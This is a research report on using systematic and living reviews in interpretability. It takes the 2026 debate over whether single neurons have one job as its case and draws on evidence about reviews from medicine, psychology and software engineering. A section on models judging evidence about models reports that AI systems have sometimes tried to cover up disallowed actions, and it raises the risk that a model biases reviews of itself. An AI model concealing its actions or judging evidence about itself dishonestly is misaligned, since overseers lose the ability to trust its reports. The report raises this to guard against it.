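In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata writes that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published example with the right structure. Cammarata also retrained the network, InceptionV1, with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

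A neuron's positive and negative activations are its two "poles". Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Counting poles favours the new view, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would be clean on both sides. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and notes that the percentage depends on how much weak activations count and on the definition of one job. The jump from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects different models, tools and definitions, and nobody has shown how much each contributed.

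A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They used a different measure, which covered what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in a Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons activate on unrelated inputs, because the two findings are based on different measures.

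In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 7.8% of certain neuron activations at each step in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by just 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, although some mixed unrelated concepts. Given a description of a neuron, a judge model distinguished text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, so passages on closely related topics would test the descriptions better.

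inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first of these tests on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but many more in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. In Goodfire's own model, the share rose from 7.8% to about 18% after inneratom-ai included a group of neurons that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. These are useful corrections, but the title overstates them. The number of neurons a model needs does not show whether each has one job, and inneratom-ai had yet to test the 90% figure.

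Experts disagreed about how much Cammarata had shown. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) lists Neel Nanda among those who dispute the claim. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood.

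### What reviewers would have had to reopen

A living review would have recorded the shift months before the essay went viral. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. A monthly search would have found this paper by February. None of the four new contributions from October and November came out in a journal, so the search would have found them only if it covered company websites and forums.

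| Earlier conclusion | Reopen? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons are too tangled to study directly, so researchers need SAEs | Yes, by February 2026 | Arora and colleagues found neurons equally sparse |
| Superposition explains the mixed neurons in InceptionV1 | Yes, in October | A discoverer of the main example now rejects it, and a different architecture made the neurons interpretable |
| Most neurons in language models mix unrelated concepts | Yes, in November, for large recent models | Two teams found otherwise with new measures; the 2023 results still describe the models tested then |
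| A network can store more features than it has neurons | No | Small artificial networks do this; the dispute is over whether large trained ones do |
| Adding SAEs does not improve on ordinary probes | No | That evidence compares performance and does not depend on what neurons represent |
| Nobody can fully explain a large model | No | Describing individual neurons does not explain how thousands of them work together |

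Reviewers can reopen a conclusion without reversing it. They might now conclude, with low certainty, that most neurons in large recent models have one main role. The certainty is low because the main percentage comes from preliminary audits, Cammarata also co-wrote the Goodfire follow-up, and the teams measured different properties. Shone and Dunlap's result is the most useful support because it comes from a different organisation and model.

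In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. Reviewers comparing SAEs with simpler tools should therefore add single neurons to their baselines.

### Existing efforts to keep evidence current

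The AI Risk Repository, which MIT researchers launched in 2024, is the closest existing effort to a living systematic review. Its team searched systematically for documents that classify AI risks, consulted experts, and extracted 777 risks from 43 documents for the first version, and has added more since. But the team catalogues risks that people have described and does not weigh conflicting experiments, so the repository could not have settled the dispute over neurons.

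The International AI Safety Report is an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, with about 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel nominated by governments. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for an annual report. The writers choose and interpret the evidence without a protocol that would let an outsider repeat the search. This approach suits a broad report for governments, which has to cover questions with few studies, but on a narrow dispute it has the same weakness as a narrative survey.

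Lan and colleagues propose a platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and partial results, and could revise them at any time. It would resemble an open forum more than a review. The platform had no users when they proposed it. Because contributors would choose what to post, reviewers could not tell from the platform what was missing, but they could search it for results that never became papers.

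The platform's most useful feature for living reviews would be a record of which claims depend on which others. If an assumption proved false, the platform would mark the claims that depend on it as very dubious and alert the people who follow them. The alert is a good idea, but the automatic downgrade could be wrong. Superposition motivated much of the research on SAEs, yet comparisons of SAEs with ordinary probes would stand even if the idea of superposition were wrong. After an alert, a person should therefore check the claim before anyone changes its rating.

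### What automation can do

Monthly updates take a lot of work, so reviewers have good reason to automate them. The living review of automation tools included 24 studies and 34 tools, 12 of them AI tools and 22 semi-automated. Reviewers used 18 of the tools to search and screen, 20 to extract data or assess bias, and 10 to combine results. Only one tool, RobotReviewer LIVE, helped update the published review.

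Across nine studies, the tools found an average of 96% of eligible papers, so they would miss about two in every 50. Precision, the share of flagged papers that were eligible, ranged from 0.2% to 100%. At 0.2%, a person has to read 500 flagged papers to find one eligible paper. These figures come from searches up to April 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. The figures are also weak evidence of how the tools would perform on interpretability research, where inconsistent terminology makes eligible papers harder to recognise.

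The evaluations may also be too favourable. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies covering 440 tasks. For 99.8% of the tasks, the studies did not report that the test set was fixed before the prompts were adjusted. If researchers tuned prompts on the same papers they used for testing, the published accuracy is too high. The living review nonetheless rated all ten screening studies it assessed as having a low risk of bias in every domain, which seems too generous.

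Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *PRISMA-LLM*, studied reporting in 888 papers on review automation. Since 2023, 38% of the papers on software products have reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of those on language models. Of 118 language-model papers with a purely positive verdict, 52% still mentioned a way the tool was not reliable enough for its intended job, so a tool that saves time may still need supervision.

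Zabaleta and Lin propose that reviewers disclose the model, prompts, settings and human checks, with more detail for more complex systems. How much testing a tool needs should depend on the possible consequences of its errors. A simple prompt that excludes papers without a human checking its decisions needs stronger testing than an elaborate system that only polishes wording.

The main guidance on using AI responsibly in reviews is RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). Cochrane and three other review organisations support it and hold that human reviewers remain responsible for the result and for the decision to use AI. The programme of a US National Academies meeting in April 2026 listed an updated version in a session by Hair and Thomas (2026), *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow*.

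Human reviewers can miss many of an AI system's screening errors if they check only a small sample. If the system excludes 5,000 papers and a reviewer finds no mistakes in a random 100, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 150 wrongly excluded papers. Reviewers can learn more by adding papers they already know are eligible and counting how many the system rejects.

AI systems can also rerun experiments. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave three systems (Mechanist, AI Scientist and the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code) one claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the paper or its code. Each system had to design and run its own test. Three human experts graded the work, and Mechanist scored 83% for experimental design and 92% for execution, ahead of the other two. Its score on safety topics was lower, at 67%. When one claim required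 a particular steering method, Claude Code used a different one, so a failed reproduction may just mean that the system tested something else.

The scores measure how well the systems worked, not how many of the 16 claims held up. The set-up also gives each system the expected answer, and the grading rewards results that match the original paper or plausibly explain the difference. To test whether Mechanist can detect a false claim, researchers could reverse half the claims before giving them to the system and check whether it refutes the reversed ones.

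### When models judge evidence about models

If Claude screens studies of whether Claude's reasoning is faithful, it is both subject and judge. The most likely problem is shared blind spots. Both language models that graded the reproductions ranked Mechanist first, as the human experts did, so favouritism towards one system does not explain the result. But the human experts saw larger differences between the systems, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the experts noticing subtler errors. Adding more models as judges may not help, because models trained on similar text can overlook the same flaw.

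A judge's training data may also include the famous papers and people's opinions of them. For a model trained before October 2026, that data would contain many confident statements that neurons are hopelessly mixed and almost none of the replies. The model might then rate a well-designed study of neurons as implausible, which would make the living review slow to change when it most needs to.

Deliberate distortion by a model is a more speculative risk. Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have sometimes tried to cover up disallowed actions. This is very different from biasing a literature review, but reviewers of safety evidence should not assume that a model will judge evidence about itself honestly.

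Reviewers can easily test for some of these problems. They can remove or swap the names of models and companies in a study and see whether the judge model's rating changes. They can also include studies with known flaws and count how many the judge model misses. For any conclusion that a release decision depends on, people should also rate the key studies themselves before they see the judge model's ratings.

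## Whether systematic reviews improve conclusions

Systematic reviews take a lot of work, so interpretability researchers have good reason to ask whether these reviews lead to better conclusions. Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers have compared reviews with expert opinion and with the results of larger studies.

### Heart attack treatments

The best-known evidence in favour is a 1992 paper by Antman, Lau and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA. They collected randomised trials of heart attack treatments and ran a new meta-analysis for each date on which another trial had come out, to find what a careful reader could have known in any given year. They then looked up what experts had recommended in 30 years of review articles and textbook chapters.

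According to the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, most experts did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs until 13 years after the combined trials could have shown that the drugs worked. For antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, the delay was 10 years. Several experts also kept recommending treatments that had no effect on deaths or were potentially harmful.

This comparison treats the combined result as correct, which would be circular without other evidence for it. For clot-dissolving drugs, that evidence came from two very large trials in 1986 and 1988, with 11,712 and 17,187 patients. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (1992), a companion paper, reports that these trials did not change what the earlier ones had established.

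The same method gave the wrong answer about magnesium. *Misleading meta-analysis*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, describes how a meta-analysis led to calls in 1993 for doctors to start using magnesium without further delay. ISIS-4, a trial with about 58,000 patients, then found no benefit. The evidence for magnesium came from a few small trials, but it had passed the same threshold (p below 0.001) as the evidence for a clot-dissolving drug that did save lives. Readers therefore could not tell from a small p-value which result to trust.

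The paper by Antman and colleagues also suggests that publishing a review is not enough. Most experts began to recommend antiplatelet drugs in 1986, six years after the first meta-analysis of them. If experts always took six years to respond, an earlier review would have saved only four of the ten lost years.

### Comparisons with larger studies

*Discrepancies between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials* (LeLorier et al., 1997) compared 19 meta-analyses with 12 later trials of at least 1,000 patients each. Across 40 outcomes, the meta-analyses failed to predict the large trial's result about 35% of the time.

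That comparison assumes that the large trial is always right. *Discrepancies among megatrials* (Furukawa, Streiner and Hori, 2000) examined 289 pairs of large trials that had tested the same treatment on the same kind of patient and measured the same outcome. The two results differed significantly in 27% of the pairs, whereas chance alone would produce about 5%. The large trials agreed with one another about as well as meta-analyses agree with large trials, so many of the failures that LeLorier and colleagues counted probably reflect real differences between trials.

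*Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials* also supports this reading. It found 15 disagreements between large and smaller trials, and a plausible explanation for ten of them. Of these, five involved different rates of illness or death in the control groups, four involved differences in how researchers ran the studies, and only one involved possible publication bias. Fixed-effect calculations, which ignore variation between studies, would have produced twice as many disagreements.

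The evidence from psychology is less comforting. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) examined 15 topics that had both a meta-analysis and a large replication, in which many laboratories ran the same preregistered experiment and reported the result whatever it was. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 topics, and on average the meta-analyses reported effects almost three times as large as the replications did. Three statistical corrections for publication bias made little difference.

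In a reply, Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, pointed out that the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.72. Topics with larger effects in the meta-analyses tended to have larger effects in the replications too, so the meta-analyses did contain information. The line that best fits their data is

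replication effect = −0.18 + 0.80 × meta-analytic effect,

with both effects in standard deviations. A meta-analytic effect of 0.8 would correspond to about 0.46 in a replication, and one of 0.4 to only 0.14. With 15 topics, the line is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that readers could trust a meta-analysis to rank effects more than to measure them.

Lewis and colleagues also doubted that publication bias explains the whole gap. As a worst case, they discarded every statistically significant result in the expected direction and averaged the rest. In 8 of the 13 meta-analyses they could test this way, the average was still larger than the replication's. However, they assumed that journals select only for significance. If results that nearly reach significance are also easier to publish than results close to zero, even the worst-case average is too high.

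Their alternative explanation is that small details of an experiment matter. In one case, the original study found an effect of 1.49 and a first replication found 0.17. After the replicators removed a few seemingly minor differences between the two studies, the effect rose to 0.71. This explanation is plausible for interpretability too, since a circuit's score can depend heavily on the ablation used.

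Interpretability currently resembles psychology before its replication projects more than it resembles cardiology. Studies cover few models, analysts have many choices in how to analyze the data, and hardly anyone preregisters, so pooled effects will probably be too large. However, running a preregistered test on a dozen new open models to check them takes far less effort than recruiting 58,000 heart patients.

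### Faults in published reviews

The comparisons above mostly concern reviews that somebody took seriously enough to check, and the average published review may be worse. Ioannidis (2016) found that the number of systematic reviews published each year rose by 2,728% between 1991 and 2014, compared with 153% for all papers in the medical database PubMed. Researchers published 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants for depression between 2007 and 2014, many of them by industry employees or people with industry ties, and the results tended to favor the sponsors.

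Ioannidis also describes how geneticists once tested small numbers of "candidate" genes for links to diseases, a method the field has mostly abandoned. Other researchers went on to publish many meta-analyses of these studies, almost all of them misleading. A meta-analysis of probing studies that lack null controls could mislead in the same way.

Ioannidis suggests that "possibly" the large majority of systematic reviews are unnecessary, misleading or conflicted, a judgement based on several partial surveys. Uttley, Quintana and colleagues (2023) were more systematic. In *The problems with systematic reviews*, they reviewed 485 articles about flaws in systematic reviews and sorted the flaws into 67 problems, such as missing relevant studies, using unsuitable methods, reporting too little for anyone to repeat the work, and letting the reviewers' interests affect the result.

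A list of 67 problems does not show how often they affect conclusions. An update, *Yet another problem with systematic reviews* (Uttley, Weng and Falzon, 2024), identified 77 articles, out of 637, that had checked whether a problem affected the reviews' conclusions. In 55 of the 77, it probably did. Because researchers tend to investigate problems that they already suspect are serious, this 71% can't be taken as the share of all systematic reviews that are wrong. The figures also depend on how the team classified the articles. The first version counted 58 articles in which reanalysis changed a conclusion, three more than the update, even though the update added 152 articles.

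The update also found that, in a random sample of 300 reviews, those that cited a reporting guideline were no more completely reported than the others. In rehabilitation journals, however, reviews that actually followed PRISMA more closely had a lower risk of bias. An interpretability journal that only asked authors to cite PRISMA would probably do little to improve reviews.

### What happened in software engineering

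Software engineering is a better guide than medicine to what might happen in interpretability. Like interpretability researchers, software engineering researchers study fast-changing artefacts, use inconsistent terms and publish mostly at conferences. They began adopting systematic reviews in 2004, after Barbara Kitchenham and others proposed borrowing the method from medicine.

*How reliable are systematic reviews in empirical software engineering?* (MacDonell, Shepperd and colleagues, 2010) compared two reviews that separate teams had carried out on the same question. The teams worked differently but reached similar answers. This early result is encouraging, but it is a single comparison on a narrow question.

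The searches have held up much less well. Li (2021), in *Stop Building Castles on a Swamp!*, tried to repeat the database searches in 311 reviews:

| Test | Reviews that passed |
|---|---|
| The database still accepts the published search terms | 133 (43%) |
| It also accepts the same search fields and dates | 39 (13%) |
| The number of results is also similar | 15 (5%) |

The last test was lenient, since Li accepted any number of results within a factor of ten of the original. One search that originally returned 234 papers now returned at most 21.

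Most of the failures came from poor reporting. For example, 204 reviews did not state which fields they had searched or which dates they had covered. Databases had also changed, so some searches that were once valid no longer run. Nine teams had put details on a website or in a technical report, but Li could still find the material for only one. When a search cannot be repeated, readers cannot use it to check what the reviewers missed, although the review's conclusion may still be right. Interpretability reviewers should therefore save the list of records that each search returned, since they may not be able to run it again.

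Another disappointment was that practitioners seldom used the results. *Motivation to Perform Systematic Reviews and their Impact on Software Engineering Practice* (Santos and Da Silva, 2013) surveyed the researchers behind 120 reviews. Of the 44 who responded, only six reported a direct effect on industrial practice. Most respondents had started their review to learn about a research area, not to solve a problem engineers had. However, *Systematic reviews in software engineering* (2013) reports that researchers viewed the method favourably overall, although they found it hard to balance rigour against effort.

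The field is still trying to fix its reporting. *SEGRESS* (Kitchenham, Madeyski and Budgen, 2022) introduced new reporting guidelines in response to repeated criticism, 18 years after the original proposal.

### Reviews of AI research

AI researchers have completed several reviews with stated methods, and some of these reviews found things that no single paper had shown. Evidence that anyone changed their practice because of them is harder to find.

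*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz et al., 2020) reviewed 81 papers to learn which methods work best for pruning (removing parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster). The question could not be answered from these papers because they used 49 datasets and 132 architectures, and rarely the same combination. More than a quarter did not compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. Each paper could look reasonable by itself, so the problem became obvious only when someone compared them.

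The team also released ShrinkBench, a set of tools for standard comparisons. The review had identified the problem correctly but did not solve it. Three years later, Huan Wang and colleagues (2023) complained in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* that the field had barely discussed what a fair comparison would be.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, studied when it helps to have a language model write out its reasoning. They combined results from more than 100 papers, then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Written reasoning helped a lot with mathematics and symbolic logic but very little with most other tasks. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, as much as 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's answer. A paper that tested only mathematics could not have found this limit.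 The new experiments make the result much more convincing because they compare the same models across all the tasks. However, the study predates most of today's reasoning models, so its figures may not apply to them. Some models now adjust how long they reason, which fits the finding, but developers had an obvious reason to do that anyway because reasoning uses a lot of computing.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the review that most resembles a medical one. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An experiment that compares people working with AI only to unaided people can therefore look like a success even when the AI would have done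 better alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues also checked whether human-AI teams did better when the AI explained its answers, and found no significant difference. The result is weak evidence about any particular explanation method, because the experiments used many kinds of explanation and the comparison was between studies. But it gives sellers of explanation tools a reason to test them on users, and to include a condition in which the AI works alone.

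In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language model benchmarks to find out whether each one measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The count shows that omitting them was normal practice, which someone reading a single paper might have mistaken for carelessness. Bean and colleagues also published a checklist for benchmark designers. Repeating the count on benchmarks released after the checklist would show whether designers are using it.

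### Reviews of how researchers evaluate explanations

Three reviews have examined how researchers test explanation methods. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at 12 major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, one in three supported the method only with selected examples, and one in five tested it with users. The team also listed 12 properties that a good explanation might have, including correctness and compactness, and matched each with ways to measure it.

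MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers and reported that only 126 (0.7%) had validated their methods with people. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looked at research on explanations in recommendation systems and found that researchers mostly tested whether a system matched its specification, and much less often whether it worked as intended in the real world.

The reviews agree that tests with people are uncommon, but their figures differ widely. Nauta and colleagues found them in about 20% of papers, Moshkovitz and colleagues in 11%, and the Lincoln Laboratory team in 0.7%. Much of this difference probably comes from the denominators. Nauta and colleagues divided by the number of papers that introduced a method. The Lincoln Laboratory team divided by everything its keyword search returned, and read by hand only the papers that also contained terms such as "user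 interview". Among the papers that claimed to be interpretable to humans, about half had tested this. Someone could therefore quote either 50% or 0.7% from the same review to suit their argument.

These reviews also provide a rough test of whether practice changed. Nauta and colleagues studied papers published by 2020, while Moshkovitz and colleagues studied papers from 2023 and 2024. User studies did not become more common between the two periods and may have become rarer. The two teams used different conferences and definitions, so the comparison could hide a real improvement, but it shows no sign of one.

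A review's sources can determine its conclusion too. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and concluded that AI safety is a broad field, much of it concerned with current systems rather than threats to human survival. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data. But the search used "robust" as one of its three main safety terms, which brings in a lot of ordinary statistics. It also left out most preprints and forums such as LessWrong, where people often discuss existential risk. The paper states these limits clearly, so readers can see that it describes the peer-reviewed literature well but is weaker evidence about what the whole field works on.

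### Other ways to settle a dispute

If two explanations predict different results, researchers can run an experiment to distinguish them, which is often quicker than a review. This is how researchers finally made progress in the group composition dispute. On a small open model, such an experiment may take only days. But the right experiment is hard to think of, and its result covers only the models tested.

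A shared benchmark is useful when researchers disagree about which of several methods does a defined job best. Building one takes a lot of work, but each new method is then easy to compare. The main risk is that researchers optimise for a bad measure, such as the two SAE benchmarks that Chanin rejected.

In an adversarial collaboration, rivals agree in advance on an experiment and which results would count against each side. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) used this approach in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of the two theories helped choose the predictions, and researchers committed to neither theory collected data from 256 people, using three methods of recording brain activity.

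Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person was looking at an image, but the team did not find this. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image disappeared, but this was mostly absent. Neither side gave up its theory. The project, which began in 2018, took about seven years to weaken both theories without choosing between them. Even so, critics could no longer say the tests were unfair to one side, and supporters had to explain results they had agreed would matter.

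Interpretability researchers could run such a project much faster, because they do not need to recruit people or scan brains. The dispute over whether single neurons have one main function would be a good candidate. The two sides could agree on a model, a random sample of neurons and a definition of "one main function" before anyone looks at the neurons.

A many-analyst study gives the same data and question to many teams. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, nine did not, and the estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly in the opposite direction) to 2.93. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) gave the same brain scans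 to 70 teams, and no two analysed them in the same way. The teams often disagreed about whether a hypothesis was true, but their underlying maps of brain activity were much more similar than their conclusions.

The second result suggests a useful check for circuits, because analysts who disagree about whether a behaviour happens in "early" or "late" layers might agree much more closely about how important each component is. A many-analyst study would also add to Mahale's multiverse analysis, which gave every combination of settings equal weight. Real analysts would avoid some combinations, so their results would show how much disagreement to expect in practice. AI agents could make such a study much cheaper, although copies of one model would probably make similar choices.

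| Approach | Main cost | Dispute it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | Months of searching and reading | Several comparable studies disagree | Cannot supply a test that nobody has run |
| New experiment | Often small, once someone has thought of the right test | Two explanations predict different results | Covers only the models tested |
| Shared benchmark | High at first, then low for each method | Which method does a defined job best | May measure the wrong thing |
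| Adversarial collaboration | Years in neuroscience, probably much less for neural networks | Rivals reject each other's tests | Needs rivals who are willing to take part |
| Many-analyst study | The time of dozens of teams | The answer may depend on the analyst | Measures disagreement without showing who is right |

Researchers can also combine these approaches. Sprague and colleagues found a pattern in published results and then tested it themselves, which was more convincing than either step would have been alone. Researchers can also use a review to choose which experiment to run, as they could have done in the attention dispute.

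### Whether the field is too young

A sceptic could accept all this and still think interpretability is too young for formal reviews. Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. Many questions have only a few studies, often of the same small model. A protocol from early 2024 would probably have assumed that neurons are too tangled to study directly, an assumption that researchers now dispute. Few people have the skills to judge this work, and reviews would take time away from their experiments.

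Researchers may also have little incentive to write systematic reviews. Henderson and Brunskill, who proposed them for machine learning in 2018, warned that conferences might reject such reviews for lack of novelty, especially when they confirm something people already believe. They also addressed the objection that researchers already review results informally, through papers that re-test many methods at once. They replied that these papers do not select studies systematically, and that agreement between independent teams with different code is a separate reason to trust a result.

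When critics object that interpretability is too young for systematic reviews, advocates can best reply by arguing that a review can be valuable even when it fails to answer its question. If reviewers cannot reach a conclusion because papers leave out important details, they learn what the field should start reporting without waiting years for everyone to notice. The pruning review did this, but its limited effect suggests that researchers will not change their reporting habits unless conferences or funders ask them to.

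The sceptic is mostly right about large reviews and pooled averages, but the argument is much weaker against a small review of one dispute. In psychology, averages can be badly inflated when researchers have many choices and publish selectively. Software engineering has produced hundreds of reviews with little benefit to practitioners. A small review, by contrast, compares only a handful of studies, which takes weeks rather than years. Unstable terminology is a reason to write down what each study measured.

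Waiting also does not stop people from drawing conclusions. A company that must decide this month whether to rely on a monitor will use some summary of the evidence, even if it is only an engineer's memory of a few well-known papers. A short review that states how it searched and tabulates the results would probably be better, provided the company can also run any experiment the review finds missing.
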